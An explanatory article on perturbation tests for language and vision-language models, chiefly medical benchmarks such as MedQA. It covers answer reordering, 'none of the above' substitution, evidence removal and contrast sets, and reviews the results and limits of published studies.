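# Perturbation-based evaluation of language and vision-language models

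## What a perturbation test is

A perturbation test evaluates an AI model by changing one part of its input and checking whether the model responds as it should. Researchers apply these tests to language models, which take in text and reply in text, and to vision-language models, which take in both images and text and reply in text. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where developers commonly report a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The score counts right answers but does not show which parts of a question led the model to them. Researchers use perturbation tests to try to find this out.

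For example, a question from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020, *What Disease does this Patient Have?*). He uses condoms with his girlfriend but recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun. He has no rash or lesions. His urine contains white blood cells, and a urine culture is negative. The test-taker must choose the most likely of four causes: *Chlamydia trachomatis*, systemic lupus erythematosus, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* or *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. The correct answer is chlamydia. The table shows the original question beside three altered versions.

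| Version | A | B | C | D | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Chlamydia | Lupus | Tuberculosis | Syphilis | A |
| Options reordered | Lupus | Syphilis | Tuberculosis | Chlamydia | D |
| Correct option replaced | None of the other answers | Lupus | Tuberculosis | Syphilis | A |
| Decisive fact changed | Chlamydia | Lupus | Tuberculosis | Syphilis | C |

Reordering the options leaves the medicine untouched. A sound model should go on choosing chlamydia, and so should answer D instead of A.

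Replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers", known as NOTA substitution, is harder for the model because the diagnosis it would look for is no longer listed. It has to reject lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis on the facts. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this change in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They argued that the clinical reasoning stays the same, so a model that reasons should do as well as before. A clinician needs to check the edit. Tuberculosis of the urinary tract can also produce white cells with a negative routine culture, so the clinician has to confirm that three days of pain after unprotected sex rule it out as the best answer.

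In the last version, the culture result changes from negative to growing acid-fast bacilli, the group of bacteria that includes *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*. The rest of the patient's story is unchanged, but tuberculosis is now the best of the four answers, so a sound model should change its answer to C.

### Benchmarks, shortcuts and contamination

A multiple-choice item is a question together with its options, and test writers call the wrong options distractors. Jin and colleagues collected MedQA's items from real and mock licensing examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan; the English part has 12,723 items. The best system they tried in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English test questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. Models available by early 2026 do far better. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized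 clinical AI in some assessments*, researchers tested three general-purpose models on 500 MedQA questions and recorded these scores: 97.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.2% for GPT-5.2 and 90.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. With scores that high, the unaltered benchmark is of little use for distinguishing between leading models.

Work on vision-language models repeatedly uses two sets of image questions, one from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and one from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA). Both pair a short case with one or more medical images. Clinicians who profiled benchmarks for *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) rated the NEJM questions high in both reasoning and visual demands, but judged most of the JAMA questions solvable from the text alone.

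A model may score highly on a benchmark by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer but is not the evidence the question's writer wanted to test. Gu and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from the words "productive cough" and "fever", which often accompany pneumonia in its training data, without interpreting the X-ray. The association is medically sound, but it is a shortcut when the question was meant to test whether the model can read the X-ray.

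A model can also score highly because benchmark questions or answers were in its training data, which is called contamination. MedQA is vulnerable to this because Jin and colleagues took its questions from freely accessible websites. To comply with fair-use law, they shuffled the options of the English questions and deleted one wrong option from each at random. MedQA therefore began as a perturbed copy of published exam questions. A model trained on the original web pages could not rely on a memorised answer letter, though memorised wording might well still help.

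A model's written reasoning is weak evidence about where its answer came from. Chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to write out intermediate steps before answering, produces a rationale that a clinician can inspect. But when Gu and colleagues audited such rationales by hand, they found correct answers with wrong justifications, including descriptions of findings that were not in the image. Changing the input and observing what happens to the answer is a more direct test.

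### Three kinds of change

An *answer-preserving* perturbation doesn't change the correct answer, so the model's answer shouldn't change either. The simplest example is reordering the options in a multiple-choice question. The model should choose the same option on each question, even if that option now has a different letter, and should have the same accuracy over the whole benchmark.

An *answer-changing* perturbation makes a different answer correct, and the model should switch to that answer, not just drop its old one. The new culture result is an example in text. Gu and colleagues did the same with images. They took NEJM questions whose answers depended on specific visual features and replaced each image with one that matched a distractor, leaving the text unchanged.

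*Evidence removal* takes away information needed to answer the question. The model should then abstain, by declining to answer or choosing an option such as "unknown", or do no better than chance. Gu and colleagues used five-option NEJM questions for this purpose, where chance is 20%, after clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer them without the image. That agreement matters because a correct answer doesn't indicate a problem if the remaining text is enough to work it out.

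Evidence removal is also the hardest of these tests to interpret on a single question. Suppose a tester deletes the whole story of the man with painful urination and leaves only the final sentence and the four options. A random guess would be right one time in four, but a medical student with no other information would do better by picking chlamydia, which is by far the most common of the four conditions in the United States. Only the success rate over many questions is informative, and even a rate above chance may reflect knowledge of which diseases are common as well as memorised answers. Gu and colleagues concede that such guessing is "not unreasonable" when the text gives so little information.

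NOTA substitution does not fit neatly into this scheme. The disease and the medical reasoning stay the same, as in an answer-preserving change, but the text of the correct option changes, so the model must give a different answer.

Whether a stable answer is good or bad depends on the kind of perturbation. Suppose a model has memorised "chlamydia" as the answer to this question and repeats it whatever the tester changes. The model passes if the tester has only reordered the options. It fails if the culture now grows acid-fast bacilli, because it has ignored the one fact that decides the case. If the tester has removed the patient's story, the input gives no basis for a confident "chlamydia". The usual summary figures are ambiguous in the same way. A high flip rate (the share of questions on which the answer changes) is bad after reordering but may be good after a change of diagnosis. A large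 accuracy drop is a fault in most tests, but it is what a tester hopes to see after removing evidence.

Testers therefore need both kinds of change to tell a steady model from one that doesn't respond to its input. The memorising model would pass every reordering test. A model that switched answers at any disturbance would look responsive if testers counted only how often its answer changed when a fact did.

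### Origins

The method is older than the medical work. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested programs that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They appended a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. For a paragraph about Super Bowl quarterbacks, the question was who had been 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. A leading system correctly answered John Elway, but it answered Jeff Dean after they added a sentence about the jersey number of a quarterback by that name in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

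A program generated such sentences by replacing words in the question with antonyms or similar names, inventing an answer of the same type as the true one, and combining the altered question and invented answer into a statement. Human workers then corrected the grammar and discarded any sentence that contradicted the correct answer. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct wording, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

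Image researchers had already shown that imperceptible noise could change a classifier's output. Jia and Liang called that weakness oversensitivity and contrasted it with overstability, which is failing to recognize that a small edit has changed the meaning. The systems they tested treated a sentence about a different game as though it were about the game in question. Today's division between answer-preserving and answer-changing tests is based on this distinction, although Jia and Liang's own test combined the two. The added sentence did not change the correct answer, but models answered incorrectly because they were overstable towards that sentence. Current practice also follows their requirement that a person agree with the answer key for the altered input.

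*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general procedure named CheckList. It borrows from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which checks how two outputs relate when the right output is unknown. An *invariance test* applies a change that should not affect the prediction, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet that the model classifies by sentiment. A *directional expectation test* applies a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the location swaps and 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase.

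The habit of stating the expected relation before running the test comes from CheckList. CheckList also removed the need for an answer key in many cases, because the tester compares two predictions. And it showed how much an accuracy figure can leave out. Two research models scored about 91% on a benchmark for judging whether two questions ask the same thing. When Ribeiro and colleagues changed a person's name in only one question of a pair, so that the two could no longer match, the models still classified the questions as matching in 35.1% and 30.1% of cases.

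A directional test may specify only the direction in which the answer should change, but the contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) usually require a particular new answer. Gardner and colleagues asked the experts who build a dataset to edit its test items by hand, as little as possible, so that the correct label changes. One item pairs a photograph with the true statement that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face. Changing "two" to "three" or "dogs" to "cats" makes the statement false. Because the edit is so small, most accidental cues in the original wording remain, and a model that relied on them will give the old answer.

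Gardner and colleagues scored each contrast set as a whole. Let C(x) be the set of edited items x′ around an original item x, each with its correct label y′. A model is consistent on C(x) only if its prediction equals y′ for every item in the set. A model that got each of four variants right 90% of the time, independently, would be consistent on only about 66% of sets. On the ten datasets they studied, models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original test items, in some cases by as much as 25%. Failing a set shows that the model departs from the correct pattern near that item, but passing does not confirm that it follows the pattern, since nobody can write every possible edit. They called this "solely negative predictive power", and it applies equally to the medical tests that came later.

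### Adversarial attacks and new questions

A perturbation test applies a change chosen in advance, regardless of how the model responds. In an adversarial attack, the tester searches for an input that makes a particular model fail. Jia and Liang ran both. One system they tested, an ensemble called BiDAF, scored 80.0 on the original paragraphs and 46.9 with one randomly chosen approved sentence added. Its score fell to 34.2 when the procedure tried every approved sentence and kept the one that lowered the score most, and to 2.7 when a search program could add any string of ten words, grammatical or not.

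The lower figures are correct, but they measure how badly the system can fail, while 46.9 is a better estimate of how it handles an ordinary distraction. Selecting the worst case also lowers human scores, which fell from 92.6 to 79.5 under the worst-of-several procedure but only to 89.2 with a single random sentence. Jia and Liang attribute much of the larger drop to the selection itself, because with up to five groups of readers, at least one is likely to get any given question wrong. Similarly, Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets without using models, so that the edits would not be tailored to one model's quirks.

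Fixed and changing tests are both useful in medicine. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) describes DAS, a framework for dynamic red-teaming, which means provoking failures in medical models with tests that change. DAS is meant to expose weaknesses that static benchmarks may overlook. A fixed set of perturbations is less thorough, but its results are easier to compare because every model faces the same changes.

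Another remedy is to test models on newly written questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents MedEvalArena, a benchmark that users can regenerate so that models are tested on questions they have not seen before. New questions deal with contamination more thoroughly than altered ones, which keep most of their familiar wording, but they are less useful for locating a fault. If a model scores 95% on an old set and 85% on a new one, the new questions may be harder or cover other diseases, or the old ones may have leaked into its training data. New questions drawn from the same kind of source as the old may well contain the same shortcuts, too. A perturbed question differs from its original only by one change that the tester selected, so any difference in the answers has to come from that change or from chance variation between two runs of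 the same model.

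## Replacing the correct answer with "none of the other answers"

A NOTA substitution changes only the text of the correct option. Testers compare a model's accuracy on the original and altered versions of a set of questions.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) illustrate the change in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* with a question about which of four molecules are steroid-based: testosterone (I), triglycerides (II), progesterone (III) and DNA (IV). The correct answer is testosterone and progesterone.

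| Version | A | B | C | D | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | I only | I, II and III | I and III | I, III and IV | C |
| NOTA substitution | I only | I, II and III | I, III and IV | None of the above | D |

The illustration puts the new option last, but in their experiments Tam and colleagues left it under the correct answer's original letter. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, answered the original question correctly. On the altered version it chose "I, III, and IV", which counts DNA as a steroid. When asked directly, it said DNA is not a steroid-based molecule, but it did not use that fact to reject the option.

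Researchers had tried this edit before, but Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, proposed it as a general way to tell reasoning from memorisation. In an ordinary question, a model can pick the option whose words it associates with the question and ignore the rest. The phrase "none of the other answers" isn't associated with any topic, so to choose it for a good reason, the model has to reject every other option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues therefore read a large fall in accuracy as a sign that the model had been relying on recall. Bedi and colleagues drew the same inference in medicine, but called the alternative to reasoning "pattern matching".

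The inference holds only if the substitution changes nothing else that matters. But the model now has to rule out several options rather than just recognise one, and choose a phrase it may have learned to avoid.

### The MedQA experiment

Bedi and colleagues sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct answer in each with "none of the other answers" (NOTA). A clinician then checked whether NOTA was now the correct answer, which left 68 questions. Between March and April 2025, the team gave six models both versions of these questions, using chain-of-thought prompts without worked examples. The models included DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

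| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy with NOTA | Accuracy drop (points) | Share of original accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.65% | 83.82% | 8.82 | 10% |
| o3-mini | 95.59% | 79.41% | 16.18 | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.24% | 61.76% | 26.47 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.65% | 58.82% | 33.82 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 85.29% | 48.53% | 36.76 | 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.88% | 42.65% | 38.24 | 47% |

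These figures come from the article's table. The article's text matches three of the drops to different models than the table does, giving 33.82 for Claude, 36.76 for Gemini and 26.47 for GPT-4o, but the counts of correct answers support the table. Claude, for example, went from 60 correct answers to 42, a drop of 18 out of 68 questions, or 26.47%.

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each answered 63 of the 68 original questions correctly, but with NOTA they answered 57 and 40 correctly, respectively. The margins of error are wide with so few questions, but the gap between the best and worst models is too large for a few odd items to explain. Bedi and colleagues concluded that clinics should use models only in supporting roles, with human oversight, until the models keep their accuracy on unfamiliar questions.

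### Larger tests on general knowledge

Most of the other evidence comes from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used 13,346 of its questions, in English and in a professional Spanish translation. They added 950 Spanish university-entrance questions from UNED-Access 2024, which had never been public, and an English translation of them. The prompt was plain, with no worked examples.

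The 16 models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on English MMLU and 50% on UNED-Access. These losses are relative to the original accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 40% is a 50% loss. In percentage points, the average drop on English MMLU was about 36. The relative losses ranged from 10% for DeepSeek-R1-70B to 92.5% for Leniachat-Gemma-2B, a small Spanish-language model, both on the English version of UNED-Access. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models on the original MMLU questions, fell from 86% to 40%.

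Tam and colleagues added a control for the presence of the phrase itself. They tested 28 commercial and open-weight models on the MMLU questions they judged suitable, asking each question in three forms: the original, one with "None of the above" (NOTA) in place of the correct option, and one with NOTA in place of a randomly chosen distractor, which left the original answer correct. They report average accuracies of 73.8% on the originals, 35.0% when NOTA was correct and 67.4% when it was a distractor. The phrase therefore lowers accuracy somewhat even as a distractor, but most of the drop appears only when it is the correct answer.

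They summarise the drop as 30% to 50%, but the range in their full results is wider. Among models that scored above 70% on the original questions, the drop ranged from 25 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 60 points for Claude 3 Haiku, which fell from 80.2% to 20.6%.

A related test found smaller drops because NOTA is usually a wrong answer in it. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) replaced one option at random in each suitable question, whether it was correct or not. Across seven benchmarks, 18 models with downloadable weights lost 12.1 points on average. Tam and colleagues' averages imply a similar drop. With four options, NOTA is correct in a quarter of the altered questions, so the expected drop is a quarter of 38.8 points plus three quarters of 6.4, or about 14.5. *WiCkeD* also left up to a fifth of the questions in a benchmark unaltered, which would reduce the expected drop to about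 12. The agreement is rough because not every benchmark has four options, but it suggests that the three MMLU studies measured much the same effect.

### Memorised questions

If models did well on the original questions because they had seen them in training, they should lose much less accuracy on questions they could not have seen. But they still lost half their accuracy on Sánchez Salido and colleagues' private UNED-Access questions, compared with 57% on MMLU, so contamination cannot account for most of the drop.

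Sánchez Salido and colleagues attribute the remaining difference of seven percentage points to contamination of MMLU. That is possible, but MMLU and UNED-Access also differ in subject and difficulty. Some subjects in their data have three options per question, which leaves fewer to reject. These subjects must come from UNED-Access, because MMLU questions always have four options.

They also claim that models lost more on questions in their original language than in translation, which would suggest that the models had memorised the wording. But their averages show a slightly larger relative loss in translation on both benchmarks. On MMLU, which was written in English, the loss was 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On UNED-Access, which was written in Spanish, it was 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English.

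Despite these results, models could still be using a broader kind of pattern matching. A model that has never seen a question may still link its wording to a familiar answer, as a student might link "steroid" to "testosterone" without checking the other options. *None of the Others* considers this kind of pattern matching as well as verbatim recall, and testing with private questions does not rule it out if the questions are about familiar facts.

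*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) offers a more specific hypothesis, that models compare the options with each other and choose the best one, even if it is wrong. That would explain why GPT-4o chose "I, III, and IV", which contains both true steroids and one compound that isn't a steroid. In the paper's tests on subsets of MMLU and of MedMCQA, a benchmark from Indian medical entrance examinations, replacing the correct answer with NOTA caused large drops in accuracy. Even when the prompt included sample questions with NOTA as the correct answer, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose it reliably.

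### Reluctance to choose the option

Exam writers often include "none of the above" as a distractor but seldom make it the correct answer. A model that has learned this pattern from its training data will avoid the phrase, however well it reasons about the subject. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggested that models might have this bias and predicted that it could push scores below chance. It may explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 66% to 9% on English MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%.

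A score below chance shows that something steers the model away from NOTA, but it doesn't identify the cause, since a model that always chose the most plausible distractor would also score below chance. Changing only the wording of the option is a better test, because the reasoning needed to reach it stays the same. When Tam and colleagues replaced "None of the above" with "Answer not found", accuracy fell from 32.3% to 13.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 47.6% to 37.6% for GPT-4o-mini. These drops must therefore come from how the models respond to the phrase.

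The same researchers then trained a Llama 3 model of that size on questions with NOTA options. They used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. When NOTA was correct, the model's accuracy on MMLU rose from 28.5% to 57.7%. When NOTA was a distractor, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 54.7%. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.6%. The model had become more willing to choose NOTA without learning much more about the subjects.

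That experiment gives a rough estimate of how much of the drop comes from reluctance to choose NOTA. Averaged over both kinds of NOTA question, the untrained model scored 46.3%, about 17 points below its accuracy on ordinary questions. After training, the average was 56.2% and the gap was about 7 points, so training removed more than half of the loss in this model. The rest may reflect a real weakness in rejecting wrong options, or the NOTA task may be harder. The estimate rests on one small model, though, and training may have improved the model's ability to check options as well as its willingness to choose NOTA.

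Medical questions show a similar sensitivity to wording. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, May 2026) tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and written cases from *JAMA Clinical Challenges*, which ask "What would you do next?" It replaced the correct option with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On the JAMA cases with three distractors, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25% and "I need assistance" 20%. Guo and colleagues infer that models are less likely to choose an option that gives them less authority, and argue that pattern matching alone does not explain such failures.

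Their three options are not equivalent, though. "None of the above" is a claim about the case, which is either true or false. A model that has confidently ruled out all three distractors has no reason to abstain by answering "I don't know". Abstaining would still be safer than giving a wrong treatment, which GPT-5.2 did in most of the remaining cases.

In another test, they offered both "None of the above" and "I don't know", and told models to choose "I don't know" only if they could not decide. GPT-5.2 chose it in fewer than 1% of cases. Across all 17 models, an average of 5% of responses on the JAMA cases were "I don't know" and 71% were wrong answers. Adding "I don't know" also changed how often some models chose the other options. With direct answers, it raised GPT-5.2's rate of wrong choices by 3 points on the JAMA cases and lowered it by 2 on MedQA.

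A comparison in CLEAR also makes it hard to read NOTA scores as a measure of reasoning. On MedQA with three distractors, Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct option 62.1% of the time when it was present and NOTA 78.2% of the time when it was absent. Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.1% and 41.3%. The small model is unlikely to be better at ruling out diagnoses but worse at finding them, so it was probably just more prone to choose "None of the above". On MMLU, Tam and colleagues found the opposite order, with the small model scoring 31.6% and the large one 46.1% when NOTA was correct. This tendency therefore seems to depend on the prompt and the questions as well as the model.

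*Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) removed the NOTA option and gave models two wrong options with the instruction to "Respond solely with A or B". A model succeeded if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer anyway. One question asked which approach is recommended when cleaning with household bleach. The options were to leave the container open indoors to keep the fumes circulating or to mix the bleach with ammonia, and GPT-4o-mini chose the open container.

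On simple addition, most models could do the sums but still chose an option when both were wrong. GPT-4o answered every question correctly when one of the two options was right, but never objected when both were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected 0.1% of the time under the standard prompt, and 99% of the time when the prompt added that the correct answer might not be among the options. Its arithmetic was the same in both conditions, so the increase came from permission to object rather than better reasoning. It is also debatable whether a model that obeys "Respond solely with A or B" has made a reasoning error. Results on 200 MedMCQA questions were similarly poor, which suggests that a medical subject did not make the models more careful.

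Guo and colleagues attribute this behaviour to training from human feedback, which rewards models for being helpful and may teach them to comply with a flawed question. They did not test that explanation, but Góral and colleagues compared several models at different stages of training and found that later training can make objections either less or more common. With the standard prompt, the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B objected to 99% of the impossible sums and its human-feedback version to 16%. For DeepSeekMath-7B, the rate fell from 92% to 12% after training on instructions, then rose to 100% after training on human preferences.

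### A harder question, sometimes with a second-best answer

Even a model with no aversion to NOTA would probably lose some accuracy, because the altered question is harder. To answer the original question, the model only has to rank the correct option above the others, so it can be unsure about two distractors and still be right. When NOTA is the correct answer, the model fails if it wrongly accepts even one distractor.

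Guo and colleagues measured how this grows with the number of distractors. The table shows their results on MedQA when models answered without writing out their reasoning.

| Distractors | GPT-5.2, correct option present | GPT-5.2, NOTA correct | 17-model average, correct option present | 17-model average, NOTA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 92.0% | 76.6% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 79.8% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
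| 3 | 92.2% | 74.0% | 62.0% | 38.4% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 65.0% | 57.4% | 30.0% |

Much of the decline is what we would expect if a model correctly rejects each distractor with probability p, independently of the others. It would then reject all k distractors with probability p^k. GPT-5.2 rejected a single distractor 92% of the time, so it should reject two about 85% of the time, three 78% and four 72%. The actual figures are a few points lower. A model's accuracy can therefore drop a lot even if it is quite reliable on each option and its reasoning doesn't change.

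The altered question can also have a defensible answer among the distractors. Test writers distinguish questions with a single correct answer, where every distractor is false, from questions with a single *best* answer, where some distractors are merely less suitable. Removing the best answer from the second kind leaves the next-best option, which makes NOTA arguably wrong. Tam and colleagues cite a question whose answer is "a fetus" and whose distractors include "an embryo", the stage just before it. They also mention a question about which gauge of cannula to use, where the next size becomes the sensible choice once the right one is removed.

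Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find such questions, estimated that they make up about 20% of MMLU, and left them unaltered. Tam and colleagues used GPT-4o to select suitable questions, but its choices matched human judgments on only 72.4% of a sample of 200, so some unsuitable questions probably remained. This may partly explain why accuracy fell by 48.1% in business ethics and 46.8% in marketing, but by only 14.6% in college mathematics. Tam and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question first and then find that it isn't listed, without evaluating each distractor.

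Medical questions are especially prone to this problem because they so often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. In the example given by Bedi and colleagues, the original answer is "Reassurance". With that option removed, NOTA is correct only if every remaining option would be inappropriate, not just less suitable than reassurance. Bedi and colleagues had a clinician check the questions, which makes their results more trustworthy than those from an unfiltered set. The check also suggests how common the problem may be, since 32 of the 100 questions were left out of the test set.

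Guo and colleagues describe no such check for CLEAR, and they acknowledge that they did not examine how close each distractor was to the truth. If 32% of their MedQA questions also had a defensible distractor, a perfect test-taker would agree with the answer key on only 68% of them when all four distractors were present, which is close to GPT-5.2's score of 65%. Defensible distractors can't fully explain the low scores, because the average model scored 30% and because a faulty answer key would not make "I don't know" less popular than "None of the above". But some of GPT-5.2's apparent errors could be sound medical judgements. This risk is greatest in the JAMA cases, which all ask what to do next. Models also chose "None of the above" least often on these cases.

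Replacing the correct answer with NOTA can also give a model credit for a wrong answer. Suppose the patient with painful urination from the earlier MedQA question has chlamydia, and the tester has replaced that option with NOTA. If the model diagnoses a kidney stone, which isn't listed, it chooses NOTA and scores a point. Educational researchers have long made the same complaint about tests for students, who can choose "none of the above" out of ignorance as well as knowledge.

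### Human test-takers

People also do worse when "none of the above" is correct. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues (2014) in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8%, a relative loss of 32%. The six models in the MedQA experiment together lost about 30% of their correct answers. The students answered different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it undermines the idea that a drop of this size shows an inability to reason or a failing peculiar to machines.

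Bedi and colleagues tested no human participants on the altered medical questions, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues left a human comparison to future work. It is therefore unknown how much a competent clinician's score would drop on the same 68 questions. The drop might be close to zero, because a clinician had already confirmed the answers, but checking an answer with unlimited time is easier than finding it in an exam.

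Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 27 ordinary questions and 3 trick questions with no valid option. On average, the volunteers answered 26.5 of the ordinary questions correctly and spotted 2.02 of the trick questions, but 14 people spotted none. Góral and colleagues conclude that over 80% struggled with the trick questions, which cannot be right on these figures. If 14 people spotted none, an average of 2.02 requires at least 29 of the other 36 to have spotted all three, so most of the volunteers noticed the problem every time. The volunteers did better than GPT-4o did on the addition questions, though the two results are not directly comparable.

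### Reasoning models

Models that reason more generally have smaller drops, as expected if the drop measures a lack of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had the two smallest drops in the MedQA experiment. On English MMLU, Sánchez Salido and colleagues found relative losses of 17% for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 27% for o3-mini, against an average of 57%. They regard this as evidence that the substitution detects reasoning. The results support that view, because reasoning models would not obviously do better on a test that measured only an arbitrary tendency to avoid a phrase.

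But the size of the drop is a poor guide to robustness when models start from different levels. Llama-2-7B-Chat had the third-smallest relative loss on English MMLU because it started at 40% and could not fall much before reaching chance. It ended at 29%, barely above chance. Elhady and colleagues' comparison of Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 has the same problem. The ordinary model lost 19.7 points and the reasoning version lost 7.3, but the reasoning version had started 14 points lower. On the altered questions, the two scored almost the same, 54.9% and 53.4%.

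Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps is not enough to produce the same benefit. All six models in the MedQA experiment had chain-of-thought prompts, and Llama-3.3-70B still lost 38 points. In Elhady and colleagues' tests on MMLU and similar benchmarks, the average drop was 5.6 points with direct answers and 5.2 with chain-of-thought. In CLEAR, chain-of-thought raised the average rate of choosing NOTA on MedQA by 4 points and ordinary accuracy by less than 1 point. The gain from chain-of-thought was much larger on Góral and colleagues' sums, where checking an option takes one line of arithmetic.

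Reasoning models lose less accuracy than other models, which is compatible with each explanation of the drop. A model that reasons at length has more chance to notice that a familiar answer is missing. It can also refute the distractors one by one, as the harder question requires, and overcome an initial reluctance to choose NOTA. The smaller losses show that extra work on a question helps, but not that the models with larger losses answered the original questions without reasoning.

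Guo and colleagues tested the chat version of GPT-5.2, the newest model in any of these studies. With three distractors and direct answers, its accuracy fell by 18 points on MedQA and 28 on the JAMA cases, compared with 29 and 39 for GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues call this drop the "humility deficit" and argue that it grows as models become larger. It does so within some model families, but it was smaller for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4o. Their discussion states that GPT-5.2 had the lowest abstention rate of all 17 models, but in their results it chose NOTA more often than any other model on the JAMA cases with three distractors.

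## Reordering or hiding the answer options

Reordering the options is the mildest change to a multiple-choice question, because it only moves the correct answer to another letter. Hiding them changes the task much more, since the model has to come up with the answer itself.

### How order affects the answer

Reordering the options can change a model's answer if the model favours some letters or positions regardless of the text beside them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* by moving the correct answer of every MMLU question to the same letter. Llama-30B scored 53.1% with the options in their original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored highest when the correct answer was always C (74.2%) and lowest when it was always D (60.9%).

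Zheng and colleagues described the effect as a product of two preferences:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(text beside that letter)

The prior is the model's preference for each letter, independent of the option texts. The belief is the probability the model would give each option text if letters had no influence. The symbol ∝ means that the products must be divided by their sum so that they add up to 1. The formula assumes that reordering changes only which text is beside which letter, not the prior or the belief.

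For example, suppose a model's beliefs about the man with painful urination are 45% chlamydia, 35% syphilis, 15% tuberculosis and 5% lupus. Its priors are 35% for A, 27% for B, 22% for C and 16% for D. Llama-30B chose the letters at roughly these rates on MMLU questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the original order, chlamydia is at A and gets 0.35 × 0.45 = 0.158, while syphilis is at D and gets 0.16 × 0.35 = 0.056. If chlamydia moves to D and the others each move up one letter, chlamydia gets 0.16 × 0.45 = 0.072 and syphilis, now at C, gets 0.22 × 0.35 = 0.077, so the model answers syphilis. The table shows the scaled probabilities for all four rotations.

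| Order (A, B, C, D) | Chlamydia | Syphilis | Tuberculosis | Lupus | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis, syphilis | 60.6% | 21.5% | 12.7% | 5.2% | Chlamydia |
| Lupus, tuberculosis, syphilis, chlamydia | 34.8% | 37.2% | 19.6% | 8.5% | Syphilis |
| Tuberculosis, syphilis, chlamydia, lupus | 39.0% | 37.2% | 20.7% | 3.1% | Chlamydia |
| Syphilis, chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis | 43.5% | 43.9% | 8.6% | 3.9% | Syphilis |
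| Average | 44.5% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 5.2% | Chlamydia |

Reordering the options can change the answer only if the model's bias toward one letter over another is stronger than its bias toward one option text over another. The largest ratio between two letters here is 0.35 to 0.16, or about 2.2. If the model assigned chlamydia more than 2.2 times the probability of any other option based on the text alone, it would choose chlamydia in every order.

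Reordering should therefore mostly change answers that the model was unsure about. When Zheng and colleagues corrected for the letter prior, the answers that changed were usually low-confidence ones, and the new answer was usually the model's second choice. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) reviews later work with a similar result, in which the flip rate tracked accuracy and uncertainty across 41 model versions and 12 benchmarks. It also cites a test of four commercial models in which position bias was detectable only when a model's ordinary accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. The best models now score above that range on MedQA, so if reordering has little effect on them, the questions may be too easy to reveal a preference for certain letters.

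In an ordinary question, the letter A always comes first, so a model that prefers A may be favoring either the letter or the first position. Zheng and colleagues separated the two with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They measured its accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four accuracies, which would be zero for a model with no preference. On MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points normally, 5.1 when they scrambled the letters so that B might label any position, and 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its choice. Most of this model's preference was therefore for letters. The result was less clear for other models, since removing the letters left a pronounced bias in Llama-30B and slightly increased the bias of Llama-2-70B on MMLU.

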